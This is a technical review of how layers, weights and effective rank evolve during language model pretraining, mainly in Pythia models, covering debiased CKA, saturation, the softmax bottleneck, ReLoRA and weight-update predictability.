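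Debiased CKA leaves the diagonals out. Let K and L be XXᵀ and YYᵀ with every diagonal entry set to zero, let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their rows, and let k and l be the sums of all their entries. The estimator that Brown and colleagues use starts from

H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + kl / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The first term compares the similarities between different tokens. The other two correct for the average level of similarity in each table, which would otherwise make unrelated tables look alike. Debiased CKA is then

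H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L))

For unrelated activations this averages close to 0 and can be slightly negative. In the random-number test by Murphy and colleagues, it stayed near 0 at every width.

Murphy and colleagues also recommend shuffling as a control. They compared image classifiers with recordings of people's brain activity, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. For one type of recording, magnetoencephalography, ordinary CKA was the same before and after shuffling, so the original score was not evidence of a real match. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. The same control would take little compute for Pythia. A researcher could shuffle the tokens in the final activations and recompute each score, and any remaining similarity would be bias. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) combines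 debiased CKA with shuffled pairs in this way to compare language models with image models.

Debiasing also makes small samples usable. Brown and colleagues processed 1,024 tokens at a time and averaged the results over 1,000 random samples, so they never had to hold a large table in memory. Averaging ordinary CKA this way would not remove its bias, because every sample would have the same bias, up to 0.33 at width 512 and 0.71 at width 2,560.

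Debiased CKA corrects for a limited number of tokens but not for a limited number of dimensions. Chun and colleagues show that it is too low when the measured dimensions are a small sample, as when electrodes record only some of the neurons in a brain region. This should not affect the settling scores, because Diehl Martinez and colleagues recorded every dimension of each sublayer's output. It could affect comparisons between models of different widths, if one treats a narrow model's dimensions as a sample of the features a wider model would have.

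### A few strong directions

Width can also affect CKA in a way that neither more tokens nor debiasing removes. The cause is the extra weight that CKA gives to directions with high variance. Suppose that one direction holds 5% of a sublayer's variance and is already in its final form at an early checkpoint. The other directions share the remaining 95% equally and have nothing in common with their final versions. The true CKA with the last checkpoint is then

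0.05² / (0.05² + 0.95² / (p − 1))

The score is 0.59 at width 512 and 0.88 at width 2,560, even though both sublayers have 95% of their variance left to change. The wider sublayer scores higher because it spreads that variance across more directions, and squaring makes many small variances count for less than a few larger ones. Variance in real activations is less evenly spread, so the actual effect of width may be much smaller.

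Language models have strong directions in their activations. *Basic facts about language models during training*, an analysis of Pythia checkpoints, describes activation outliers far more extreme than those in the weights. Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, which covers another open model family, cites earlier work in which a few activation dimensions grow much larger than the rest during pretraining. If these dimensions took their final form early in large models and late in small ones, CKA would show large models settling earlier even if everything else changed at the same pace. Removing the strongest directions from each sublayer's activations and recomputing the scores would test this.

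CKA can also change when the network's behavior does not. Murphy and colleagues cite work in which Davari and others altered the score almost at will by shifting a subset of the data points.

In ordinary use, though, CKA can detect differences that matter. Brown and colleagues examined 100 copies of the language model BERT that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All had nearly the same accuracy on standard test data, but on a harder test some relied on shared words and failed, while others used sentence structure. Using only the standard data, they compared the ten models that did best on the harder test with the ten that did worst. CKA separated the two groups in the later layers but not in the early ones.

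A functional test called stitching, which feeds the lower layers of one model into the upper layers of another, confirmed this. Joining the two kinds of model in the early layers caused almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy dropped substantially when more than three quarters of the layers came from the model supplying the lower layers. In this case, CKA and stitching identified the same layers.

Stitching could also test whether layers have settled. A researcher could connect the lower layers of an early Pythia checkpoint to the upper layers of the final one and train only a linear map between them. The map would correct for any rotation of the activations, which CKA also ignores. If the 2.8B model's lower layers at 20% of training worked almost as well as the final ones, their high CKA scores would reflect similar function and not just similarity in a few high-variance directions.

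### Measuring against the last checkpoint

Every settling curve ends at 1 because its last point compares a set of activations with itself, so even a layer that never stops changing appears to converge.

For example, a single hidden unit might compute h = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ from two independent inputs, with the angle θ turning at a constant speed throughout training. The CKA between any checkpoint and the last one is then the squared cosine of the angle θ has left to turn. The table compares a unit that turns 33 degrees over the whole run with one that turns 56 degrees.

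| Total turn | CKA at 20% of training | At 50% | At 80% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 degrees | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 56 degrees | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1 |

At 20% of training, the two units' scores match the MLP averages for the largest and smallest Pythia models, although neither unit ever slows down and one just moves less far than the other. A score of 0.8 at that point can therefore mean that a layer changed quickly and then nearly stopped, or that it drifted slowly throughout training. The 2.8B model might drift more slowly because its peak learning rate is less than a sixth of the 70M model's.

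The rest of the curve helps to distinguish these cases, since it should stay high and nearly flat if the layer has nearly stopped changing. A more direct test compares each checkpoint with the next one, at equal intervals. The similarity score stays constant if the layer drifts steadily and rises towards 1 if it is settling. Pythia's public checkpoints are frequent enough for this test, so it doesn't require training a new model.

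The choice of endpoint also affects the scores, because the weights were probably still changing when training stopped. If the unit that turns 33 degrees kept turning at the same speed for a second run of equal length, the checkpoint that scored 0.80 against the old endpoint would score 0.26 against the new one. The drop would probably be smaller in a real run, because the falling learning rate slows the change in the weights. Scoring against several reference points, such as steps 50,000, 100,000 and the last, would show how much the ranking of the models depends on where training ended.

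A small model's last checkpoint may not be its best. Diehl Martinez and colleagues note that the performance of small models tends to degrade late in pretraining, a problem known as saturation. Part of a small model's slow approach to its final state could therefore be movement towards a worse one. Using its best-performing checkpoint as the reference would show whether its layers had come close to a good solution earlier and then moved away from it.

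### Other model families and larger sizes

No one appears to have published a repeat of this comparison on another model family, or on any model above 2.8 billion parameters. Diehl Martinez and colleagues say they do not know whether their results extend beyond Pythia and the Pile. The ITDA check by Leask and colleagues comes closest, but it uses the same family and stops at 410 million parameters. Brown and colleagues studied models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, but compared finished models with each other instead of following them through training.

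The Pythia analysis could be repeated with Pico, a pair of software libraries for training small language models and analyzing how they learn, which Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues introduced in *Pico* (2025). According to the doctoral thesis *Towards the Efficient, Scientific and Accessible Development of Small Language Models* (2025), Pico grew out of that analysis, which had exposed a disconnect between the tools for training models and those for studying them. The project released four models with 11, 65, 181 and 570 million parameters, each trained for 125,000 steps on 250 billion tokens of Dolma, an English dataset. Pico's analysis library includes CKA, but the paper's two case studies use other measures to examine changes to the training method, and do not compare how layers settle across model sizes.

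Pico can save activations during training, either on the current batch or on a fixed evaluation batch. A study of when layers settle would need the fixed batch, because CKA requires the same tokens at both checkpoints. Repeating the analysis on the four Pico models would test whether the result holds with different data and a different architecture, but the largest is only slightly bigger than Pythia's 410M model. Pythia's 6.9B and 12B models are the obvious candidates for larger sizes. They have public checkpoints at the same steps as the five models in the study and were trained on the same text.

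## Effective rank as an explanation for slow small models

The layers of small models may settle slowly because their weight matrices have low effective rank, meaning that they use too few of the directions available to them. Diehl Martinez and colleagues raise this possibility because the Pythia layers that settled late also tended to have matrices of lower effective rank. Other researchers have linked low rank to saturation, in which small models lose performance late in training, but newer experiments cast doubt on that link. Nobody seems to have changed a model's rank and measured when its layers settle, which would test whether low rank slows them.

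### Counting the directions a matrix uses

A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are those amounts. Ordinary rank counts the singular values that are not zero. Trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so their ordinary rank is nearly always the maximum. Effective rank also depends on how evenly the singular values are spread. Dividing each one by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

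ER = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Proportional effective rank, or PER, divides this by the number of dimensions, so that matrices of different sizes can be compared. Two matrices with four dimensions show how it works:

| Singular values | Shares | Entropy | Effective rank | PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 each | 1.39 | 4 | 1 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 2.56 | 0.64 |

Both have an ordinary rank of 4, but the second matrix mostly uses one direction.

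Diehl Martinez and colleagues define the divisor in PER as the size of the sublayer's intermediate vector. In a Pythia MLP, this is four times the model's width, but the matrix's effective rank can't exceed the width, so PER could never exceed 0.25. Their cutoff for a high PER is 0.95, so they presumably divided by the smaller dimension.

A matrix can have a high PER before any training. For large matrices of independent random numbers, random matrix theory gives a PER of about 0.97 if one side is four times as long as the other, and about 0.81 if the matrix is square. An untrained MLP matrix therefore starts near the maximum. A later fall means that training has strengthened some directions much more than others, which could be a fault or a normal result of learning.

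### Rank and early settling in Pythia

At each checkpoint, Diehl Martinez and colleagues computed the PER of the matrices that map each sublayer's intermediate vector back to the residual stream. In larger models the PER was slightly higher and leveled off early. In smaller models it kept falling throughout training, mainly in the later layers.

The gradients of these matrices differed more. In larger models they covered a larger share of the available directions, and this share declined gradually. In smaller models the share was less stable, again mainly in later layers. The 2.8B model's attention gradients were an exception, with a lower average PER than those of smaller models. Diehl Martinez and colleagues attribute this to early settling, since gradients in layers that have stabilized cover fewer directions. If they are right, settling can change the rank, so a correlation between the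 two could reflect causation in either direction.

They measured that correlation by labeling each layer as high or low in PER and as early or late to settle. A layer settled early if it reached a CKA of 0.45 within the first 10% of training. Its weights counted as high if their PER was at least 0.95 at the end of training, and its gradients if their PER was at least 90% of the highest final value in the same model. The table gives the Matthews correlation between the PER and settling labels, which is 1 if they agree on every layer and 0 if they are unrelated.

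| Matrices | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Attention gradients | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| MLP weights | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| MLP gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

The correlations are strongest in the small models, where they are calculated from the fewest layers. The 70M model has only six, so a coefficient of 0.63 is possible only if the labels disagree on exactly one layer, and that layer makes the whole difference between 0.63 and 1.00. Even perfect agreement is weak evidence with so few layers. If three of the six settle early and three have a high PER, the two groups would be identical by chance one time in 20.

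Depth could produce the same correlations between effective rank and convergence. Early layers settle first in all five models, and the later layers lose the most rank in the small ones. Any two properties that change with depth will tend to correlate across layers, even if neither affects the other. Comparing layers at the same depth in runs with different seeds would remove this problem.

The timing of the measurements also complicates a causal reading. The label for weights uses the PER at the end of training, but the label for settling uses the first 10% of training. A layer's final rank cannot have caused it to settle early, although its rank during that early period might have.

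The MLPs are the clearest problem for this explanation. Diehl Martinez and colleagues suggest that the correlation for MLP weights is weak because these matrices have a high PER throughout training in every model except the 70M one. But the 160M model's MLP activations were still far from their final state after a fifth of training, so low rank in the MLP weights cannot explain that delay, though low rank in the gradients still might. Diehl Martinez and colleagues call the relationship between effective rank and convergence "purely correlational" and propose raising a layer's rank to see whether the layer converges sooner.

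### Saturation and the softmax bottleneck

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured saturation in Pythia and found that the loss on the Pile eventually rose in models of up to 410 million parameters. For the 160M model, they compared the last checkpoint with the best one:

| Test | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Lambada (predicting a passage's last word), accuracy | 40.3% | 38.0% |
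| SciQ (science questions), accuracy | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions), accuracy | 46.5% | 43.2% |
| WikiText, perplexity (lower is better) | 30.47 | 33.4 |

They also fitted a scaling law, which predicts loss from model size and training tokens, to the models with at least 410 million parameters. The smaller models' final checkpoints did about 8% worse than the law predicted, and their best checkpoints about 4% worse.

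Godey and colleagues attribute saturation to the softmax bottleneck. The readout turns a hidden state of D numbers into scores for V tokens, where V is about 50,000 in Pythia. A table of these scores for every possible context has rank at most D. If the table of true log-probabilities has a much higher rank, the model cannot match them all.

In an extreme case, a model has a width of 1 and three tokens with readout weights of −1, 0 and 1. The middle token always scores 0, and one of the others scores higher unless the hidden state is exactly 0, so the middle token can never be the single most likely token. At a width of 2, the readout vectors can be arranged in a circle, which lets any token be the most likely, but the model's ability to get all the probabilities right at once is still limited.

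Godey and colleagues tested how much rank a readout needs by freezing several trained models and training new readouts of limited rank on their hidden states. Predictions became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, whatever the model's size. The 70M and 160M Pythia models are below this level, with widths of 512 and 768. The 410M model is just above it, with a width of 1,024.

The readouts of small Pythia models also changed during training. Their singular values became more and more even, then one abruptly became much larger than the rest. At about the same time, the loss rose and the final hidden states of different tokens began to point in similar directions. The readouts of larger models stayed more stable.

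A width limit cannot explain this timing on its own, because the limit is present from the first step. It also fits the 410M model poorly, since that model's loss rose late in training but its final hidden states did not become strongly aligned. Godey and colleagues note that they could follow saturation in only one model family, and that OPT-125M, a small model from another family, showed no strong alignment.

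### The readout also limits the gradient

The readout affects learning in every layer, because the gradient passes through it before reaching them. The gradient with respect to the scores has V numbers for each token, and the readout reduces it to D. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, found that 95–99% of this gradient's norm lies in directions that the readout removes. The part that remains is more than 1–5% of the norm, because the two parts are perpendicular and their squared lengths add up to the square of the total. If the removed part has 95% of the length, the remaining part has √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%.

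Width should affect how much of the gradient remains. A random selection of D directions would preserve about √(D/V) of the gradient's length, where D is the model's width and V is the vocabulary size. For Pythia, this is 0.10 at a width of 512 and 0.23 at 2,560, which is within the range that Godey and Artzi measured in several model families. They also tested how much a step along the remaining gradient lowers the loss, and found nearly identical results for the 1B and 1.4B Pythia models, which have the same width but different depths. This suggests that the effect depends on width rather than the total number of parameters.

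They then varied the readout's rank directly by training eight models with the same six-layer transformer, which had a width of 4,096, but with readout ranks from 32 to 4,096. Each model trained on about 11 billion tokens. The full-rank model matched the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, a 16-fold speedup. This is good evidence that a narrow readout slows learning, but the ranks cover a far wider range than the widths of the five Pythia models. Between ranks of 2,048 and 4,096, the average benchmark score differed by only 0.55 points.

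The experiment changed both what the readout can express and what gradient it passes back. To separate these effects, Godey and Artzi trained a model on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one token. A transformer of width 2 or more can represent this rule, but their model, with a width of 576, failed to learn it properly when the vocabulary had 131,072 tokens. The gradient is a plausible cause, but the larger vocabulary also meant fewer examples of each token, about 300 compared with about 40,000 for a vocabulary of 1,024.

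None of this directly explains why small models get worse late in training. In OLMo 2 1B, the share of the gradient lost at the readout stayed nearly constant throughout training. Losing a constant share of the gradient could slow a narrow model from the start, but something else would have to change for its performance to fall.

### Gradients that cancel

Mircea, Lobacheva and Rish (2024), in *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation*, describe one such change. They split the gradient into an attractive part, which raises the score of the correct token, and a repulsive part, which lowers the scores of all the others. With respect to the final hidden state h, the gradient is

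∇h = −(1 − pₜ)uₜ + Σ pⱼuⱼ

where t is the correct token, the sum runs over all other tokens, p is the probability the model gives a token, and u is that token's readout vector.

The two parts can nearly cancel if the readout vectors point in similar directions. Suppose the correct token has the vector (1, 0.1) and a probability of 0.5, and the only alternative has the vector (1, −0.1). The attractive part is (−0.5, −0.05) and the repulsive part is (0.5, −0.05). Each has a length of about 0.5, but their sum, (0, −0.1), has a length of only 0.1. Little of the correction signal therefore reaches the layers below, even though the model still assigns half its probability to the wrong token.

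Mircea and colleagues found that in small Pythia models, the two parts of the gradient became completely opposed at about the time of saturation, which they call total dissent. Both parts grew very large while the overall gradient shrank. Total dissent came later in larger models and did not appear in those that never saturated.

In both the 14M and 1B models, loss on the most frequent tokens leveled off within a few thousand steps, and loss on the rarest tokens rose. The models differed on tokens of medium frequency, where the 1B model kept improving throughout training but the 14M model stopped midway.

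Mircea and colleagues present total dissent as a hypothesis about how learning stalls, but they leave its cause open. A follow-up, *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), examines an earlier slowdown, in which the rate of improvement drops abruptly near the start of training.

### Low rank without saturation

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether low rank in the readout causes saturation. The study uses 108 OLMo-style models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, trained with different amounts of data, batch sizes, weight decays and learning rates.

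One OLMo model copied the configuration of Pythia-14M, except that its attention and MLP sublayers ran in sequence instead of in parallel. Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training as the effective rank of its readout dropped sharply, but the OLMo model showed neither change. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained the OLMo model on 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32, its effective rank fell much lower, but its loss still did not rise.

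A small model can therefore have a low-rank readout without saturating. The cause of saturation is less clear. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect Pythia's parallel sublayers, and note that the largest singular value of Pythia's readout was far higher than in their own models. The low-rank model lost its rank gradually, so a sudden collapse might still be harmful.

Training settings strongly affected rank. Larger batches and stronger weight decay both raised it but did not reliably lower the loss. The smallest models performed best with weak weight decay, even though it lowered their rank. Batch size affected rank less in larger models, so training small and large models with the same settings can give them different ranks. Pythia used one batch size for every model, which could explain part of the rank difference between its sizes. However, these experiments measured the readout, and the matrices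 inside the layers may respond differently.

### An attempt to expand rank

Weiss, Africa and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant experiment on the layers themselves. In *Investigating ReLoRA*, they used Pico, whose analysis library includes PER as well as CKA, to test a training method they thought might relieve the rank bottleneck in small models.

ReLoRA builds on LoRA, a method for fine-tuning models with fewer trainable parameters. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, called adapters, whose product is added to W. If the adapters have an inner dimension of r, their product has a rank of at most r. ReLoRA periodically merges the product into W and starts again with new adapters. The total change to W is a sum of several low-rank updates, so it can have a higher rank than any one of them.

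Weiss and colleagues trained models with about 11 and 66 million parameters, along with ordinary Pico models of nearly the same sizes. Each of the four runs took 20,000 steps and used 41.9 billion tokens. The adapters had rank 16 and restarted every 2,000 steps.

ReLoRA generally lowered PER instead of raising it. PER stayed flat in the ordinary models but kept falling in the ReLoRA models, except in the attention matrices of the smaller model. At 11 million parameters the loss was almost the same with either method, but at 66 million ReLoRA did clearly worse. It also scored lower on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, especially at the larger size.

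The settings help explain this result. Ten stages with adapters of rank 16 can change a matrix in at most 160 directions. The 11M model has a width of only 96, so this limit need not restrict it. But the 66M model has a width of 384, and ordinary training can change all 384 directions from the first step. ReLoRA can reach a higher rank than LoRA, but it still restricts updates compared with ordinary training. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when a small model's rank goes up.

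It is also not clean evidence that lower rank does harm, because ReLoRA used a different learning rate schedule, discarded most of the optimizer's accumulated averages at each restart, and at the larger size trained 40 million parameters rather than 65 million. Weiss and colleagues ran each model once, with a single set of ReLoRA settings, and left out the initial period of ordinary training used in the original ReLoRA work. They did not measure when layers settled.

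PER stayed flat in the ordinary Pico models but fell steadily in small Pythia models, so the decline may not be typical of small models. However, the Pico runs covered only about 14% as many tokens as Pythia's, and a decline could have started later.

Other experiments show that restricting rank does not always hurt. *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes Spectron, a method that keeps the weight matrices themselves at low rank. In a 94-million-parameter model, limiting the rank to an eighth of the input dimension made learning much worse, but at the higher ranks tested, Spectron did better than ordinary full-rank training. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde and Deshpande, 2026) compares five low-rank methods, including ReLoRA, with ordinary training at 60 to 350 million parameters. Even when the models predicted text about equally well, their activations differed from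 those of the ordinary model, and the difference grew in later layers as training went on. Rank can evidently affect what later layers compute without changing the loss much.

Rank can also fall while training speeds up. *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (Africa, Weiss et al., 2025) alternated next-token prediction with short tasks that had the model choose a missing word from 32 candidates. Pico models of all four sizes reached the training loss of their ordinary counterparts 1.3 to 1.6 times sooner, while the PER of their attention matrices declined. The speedup is hard to interpret because the training objectives differed, and after 6,000 steps the three larger models were worse than their counterparts at predicting held-out text.

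A direct test would raise PER without otherwise changing the recipe, for instance by adding a small penalty on uneven singular values in the sublayer matrices, and compare when the layers settle with and without the penalty. Pico's standard models suit this test because, according to Africa and colleagues, they all have 12 layers and differ only in width. If the penalty raised PER but the narrow models settled no sooner, low rank would be a poor explanation for their slowness.

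## How the weights move at different sizes

The activations of larger Pythia models settle earlier, but their weights probably don't. Wang and colleagues found that organized patterns of movement inside the attention matrices appear later in larger models. Yunis (2026) compared four Pythia models in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* and found that neighboring matrices lined up with each other much later in the largest. Neither result directly contradicts the CKA curves, because weights can keep changing after activations have settled.

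### Why activations can settle before weights

CKA mostly reflects the directions that a weight matrix stretches most. Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and 99 others by a factor of 2. At an early checkpoint, the strong direction has its final form, but the outputs along the 99 weak ones are uncorrelated with their final versions. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the CKA of the outputs is 100² / (100² + 99 × 4²) ≈ 0.86. The cosine similarity of the weights, which treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and is 0 for unrelated lists, is much lower, at 10² / (10² + 99 × 2²) ≈ 0.20.

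Conversely, if the 99 weak directions were final and the strong one was not, the weights would score 0.80 and the activations only 0.14.

Yunis found that the singular vectors with the largest singular values reached their final directions before the others in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a small transformer language model. Singular vectors are the input and output directions that belong to each singular value of a matrix. Yunis compared these vectors during training with those of the same rank at the end. When the smaller half of the singular values was removed from every matrix except the final layer's, the loss stayed close to the full model's, so late movement in directions with small singular values may have little effect on the output.

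The singular values can also settle before the singular vectors. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters and LLaMA models with 0.5 and 2 billion. They divided each matrix's singular values by their sum and tracked how these normalized values changed. In the smallest model, the normalized values changed quickly for about 1,000 steps, while the loss fell from about 10 to 4. The changes then shrank from a peak of about 0.01 to about 0.0001, though the weights were still far from their final values. The normalized values also stabilized early in the other three models. Effective rank depends only on these values, so it can level off while the singular vectors are still changing.

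Zhang and colleagues also use cosine similarity to compare singular values and weights with their final versions. This measure favors the singular values because sorted lists of positive numbers always score as somewhat similar. For example, the very different lists 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7, 1, 1, 1 score 0.69, whereas two unrelated weight matrices would score about 0. The drop in the size of the changes is better evidence.

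A proof for a simplified one-layer transformer shows that the change per step eventually stays below a bound proportional to the learning rate divided by the size of the weights. This would suggest smaller changes in the larger Pythia models, which have lower learning rates. But the proof assumes that the weights grow at every step, and Ai2 found that the overall size of the weights in OLMo 7B shrank throughout pretraining.

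### Predicting the next movement from recent ones

Wang and colleagues tested whether recent changes in the weights predict later changes. They treated the difference between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart as one update. At each of 123 points between steps 7,000 and 129,000, they compared recent updates with the weights' total movement over the following 5,000 steps.

Their simplest measure is sign agreement, the share of weights that next move in the same direction, up or down, as in the latest update. It should be about 0.5 if the two are unrelated. A second measure, the future residual ratio (FRR), applies to a group of weights:

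FRR = ‖Δ − PΔ‖ / ‖Δ‖

Here Δ is the group's movement over the next 5,000 steps, and PΔ is the part of Δ that a weighted sum of up to five recent updates can reproduce. FRR is 0 if the group moves only in combinations of its recent directions and 1 if it moves in an entirely new direction.

The two measures can disagree. If four weights last moved by (2, 1, −1, 1) and next move by (−4, −2, 2, −2), every sign has flipped, so sign agreement is 0. But the new movement is −2 times the old one, so FRR is also 0. A group of weights that swings back and forth along one line is therefore highly predictable by FRR, even if the weights make no net progress.

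In the 70M model, sign agreement in the attention and MLP matrices quickly fell below 0.5 and stayed there, which means that the weights were partly reversing their recent movement. The median fell as low as 0.426 in this model and 0.424 in the 160M model. In the 410M model it stayed near 0.44 from step 60,000 to step 85,000, then rose to almost 0.49. In image classifiers, Wang and colleagues found that lower sign agreement correlated with a shorter net distance relative to the path traveled (0.978). Weights can therefore keep moving without getting far, which is another way for activations to stay stable.

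Biases and normalization parameters were more predictable than matrix weights at every model size and every point measured. But they are a tiny part of the network. The 70M model has about 41,000 of them, compared with 18.9 million weights in its attention and MLP matrices.

### Predictable pockets

Most groups of matrix weights are hard to predict, but a few have a much lower FRR. Wang and colleagues call these groups predictable pockets. They looked for these pockets mainly in the QKV matrix, which computes the query, key and value vectors for each attention head. The queries and keys determine how much weight each token's value vector gets in the head's average. Each row of the matrix computes one entry of one of these vectors.

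A row counts as a pocket if its FRR is below 0.7. This means that more than half of its movement, measured by squared length, lies in directions spanned by recent updates, since 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If a row with 512 weights moved randomly, the expected share would be at most 5/512, or about 1%. Wang and colleagues date the onset of pockets to the first time more than 5% of the rows in some layer qualify at three consecutive checks, spaced 4,000 steps apart.

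| Model | Onset in QKV | Highest share of QKV rows in any layer | Highest share in the second MLP matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | Step 20,000 | 42.1% (layer 5 of 6, step 84,000) | 6.9% (layer 6, step 84,000) |
| 160M | Step 20,000 | 32.8% (layer 9 of 12, step 92,000) | 15.7% (layer 12, step 108,000) |
| 410M | Step 48,000 | 43.2% (layer 22 of 24, step 116,000) | 5.2% (layer 24, step 116,000) |
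| 1.4B | None by step 128,000 | 3.0% (layer 16 of 24, step 128,000) | 1.8% (layer 24, step 12,000) |

The 1.4B model may develop pockets late rather than not at all. Their share began to rise around step 100,000 and was still rising at the last measurement.

Activations settle from the bottom layer up, but pockets do not follow that order. In the 70M model, pockets appeared first in the last layer, where they peaked at 22.1% of rows at step 28,000. They then spread in layer 4, and layer 5 had its much larger peak at step 84,000. In the 410M model, pockets increased in layers 19 to 22 together, late in training.

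Wang and colleagues scanned the attention output matrix row by row only in the two smaller models, where its share of pockets reached about half that of the QKV matrix in the same layers. In the MLPs, only the second matrix had a notable share of pockets, and that share always peaked in the last layer. MLP pockets were also short-lived. In a separate count that used larger groups, a typical QKV pocket in the 70M model lasted for five consecutive checkpoints, while a typical MLP pocket lasted for one.

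### What delays pockets in larger models

Pockets appear much later in the 1.4B model than in the 410M model. Both have 24 layers, so extra depth can't explain the delay. The cause could be width, parameter count or learning rate, but we can't tell which from these two models alone.

Parameter count does not seem to be the whole explanation. If it set the timing, the 1B model, which is as wide as the 1.4B model, should have developed pockets sooner, but their share never exceeded 0.33%. This is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues exclude the 1B model from their comparisons across sizes, partly because its training used a different number format and one of its public checkpoints is faulty.

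The learning rate could matter through weight decay, which pulls steadily on the weights and makes their movement easier to predict. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay raised sign agreement to nearly 0.90 and lowered FRR to about 0.28. The strongest setting gave the most predictable movement but 70.7% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for the next strongest, so predictable movement does not necessarily mean useful learning. AdamW multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so the pull per step is weaker in larger Pythia models, which use lower learning rates. This could delay their pockets.

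Weight decay is unlikely to be the whole cause, because weights in the 70M model's QKV pockets tended to grow rather than shrink. By step 129,000, the magnitude of the median pocket weight had increased more than that of 93% of QKV weights.

Another possibility is that pockets are a sign of saturation. In the 70M and 160M models, the share of pockets peaked after the training loss reached its minimum, around steps 50,000 and 76,000. But the 410M model had an equally large peak while its training loss was still falling or flat.

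The order of the models also depends on the definition of a pocket. Wang and colleagues' second definition compares the FRR of each group of weights, such as those that compute one head's queries, with that of same-sized groups made by shuffling weights between groups. By this measure, the step at which early structure in the QKV matrices collapsed did not follow model size. It collapsed at step 43,000 in the 14M model, 28,000 in the 31M, 20,000 in the 70M, 71,000 in the 160M and 25,000 in the 410M, and did not collapse in the 1.4B model during the period studied.

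The collapse in the 70M model is also misleading. Between steps 19,000 and 20,000, the number of pockets fell from 51 to 3 because the threshold set by the shuffled groups dropped from 0.994 to 0.720. The median FRR of the real groups hardly changed (0.9959 to 0.9952). A check at step 25,000 found about 1% of the weights, spread across many heads, moving together. Shuffling put some of these weights in every group, which may explain the lower threshold. The real groups no longer stood out, even though the matrix as a whole had become more organized.

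### Alignment between neighboring matrices

Yunis measured whether the strongest output directions of one matrix match the strongest input directions of the next. If uⱼ is the output direction with the jth largest singular value in the first matrix, and vⱼ is the corresponding input direction in the second, both with length 1, their alignment is

Aⱼ = |uⱼ · vⱼ|

Alignment is 1 if the two directions lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. The alignment of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), for example, is 0.6. Yunis also averages the alignment of the ten strongest directions into a single score.

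Some theories of deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their matrices, assume that neighboring matrices start out aligned. In those theories, larger singular values grow faster, which lowers the rank. Yunis found little alignment at the start of training in the practical networks described above. The strongest directions became weakly aligned soon afterwards, and this alignment then became more diffuse, but the rank still fell.

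Yunis compared the 160M, 410M, 1.4B and 2.8B Pythia models and found that effective rank changed similarly at all four sizes. Diehl Martinez and colleagues, by contrast, found that it kept falling in small models and leveled off early in larger ones. The results may differ partly because Yunis uses the entropy of the singular values without taking its exponential, which makes differences in rank look smaller. The strongest directions aligned much later in the 2.8B model than in the smaller ones, although its activations settled earliest.

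The comparison covers only the seventh layer's MLP in each model. That layer is just past the middle of the 160M model but in the first quarter of the 2.8B model. Early layers usually settle first, so this difference in position should have made the larger model's MLP align earlier and is unlikely to explain why it aligned later.

Chance alignment doesn't explain it either. Two random directions in n dimensions have an average alignment of about √(2 / (πn)). For vectors the size of the MLP's hidden layer, this is 0.014 in the 160M model and 0.008 in the 2.8B model. Yunis noticed less noise at larger sizes and suggests this as a possible reason, but less noise should make a weak alignment visible sooner rather than later.

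A lower learning rate is a more plausible cause. Yunis found that alignment increased with the learning rate in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The 2.8B model's peak learning rate was about a quarter of the 160M model's, so the late alignment could result from the training recipe rather than size.

### Do these results fit earlier settling?

Weight norms give some evidence that larger models settle earlier. *Basic facts about language models during training* reports that the norms of Pythia's MLP weights rose quickly, peaked between about steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then fell. The fall was smaller in larger models, and in the largest one studied, now called the 1.4B model, the norms nearly leveled off. The distance of these weights from their initial values followed a similar pattern. The paper suggests that weight decay caused the fall. The larger models' lower learning rates also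 weaken weight decay, so this difference too may come from the training settings.

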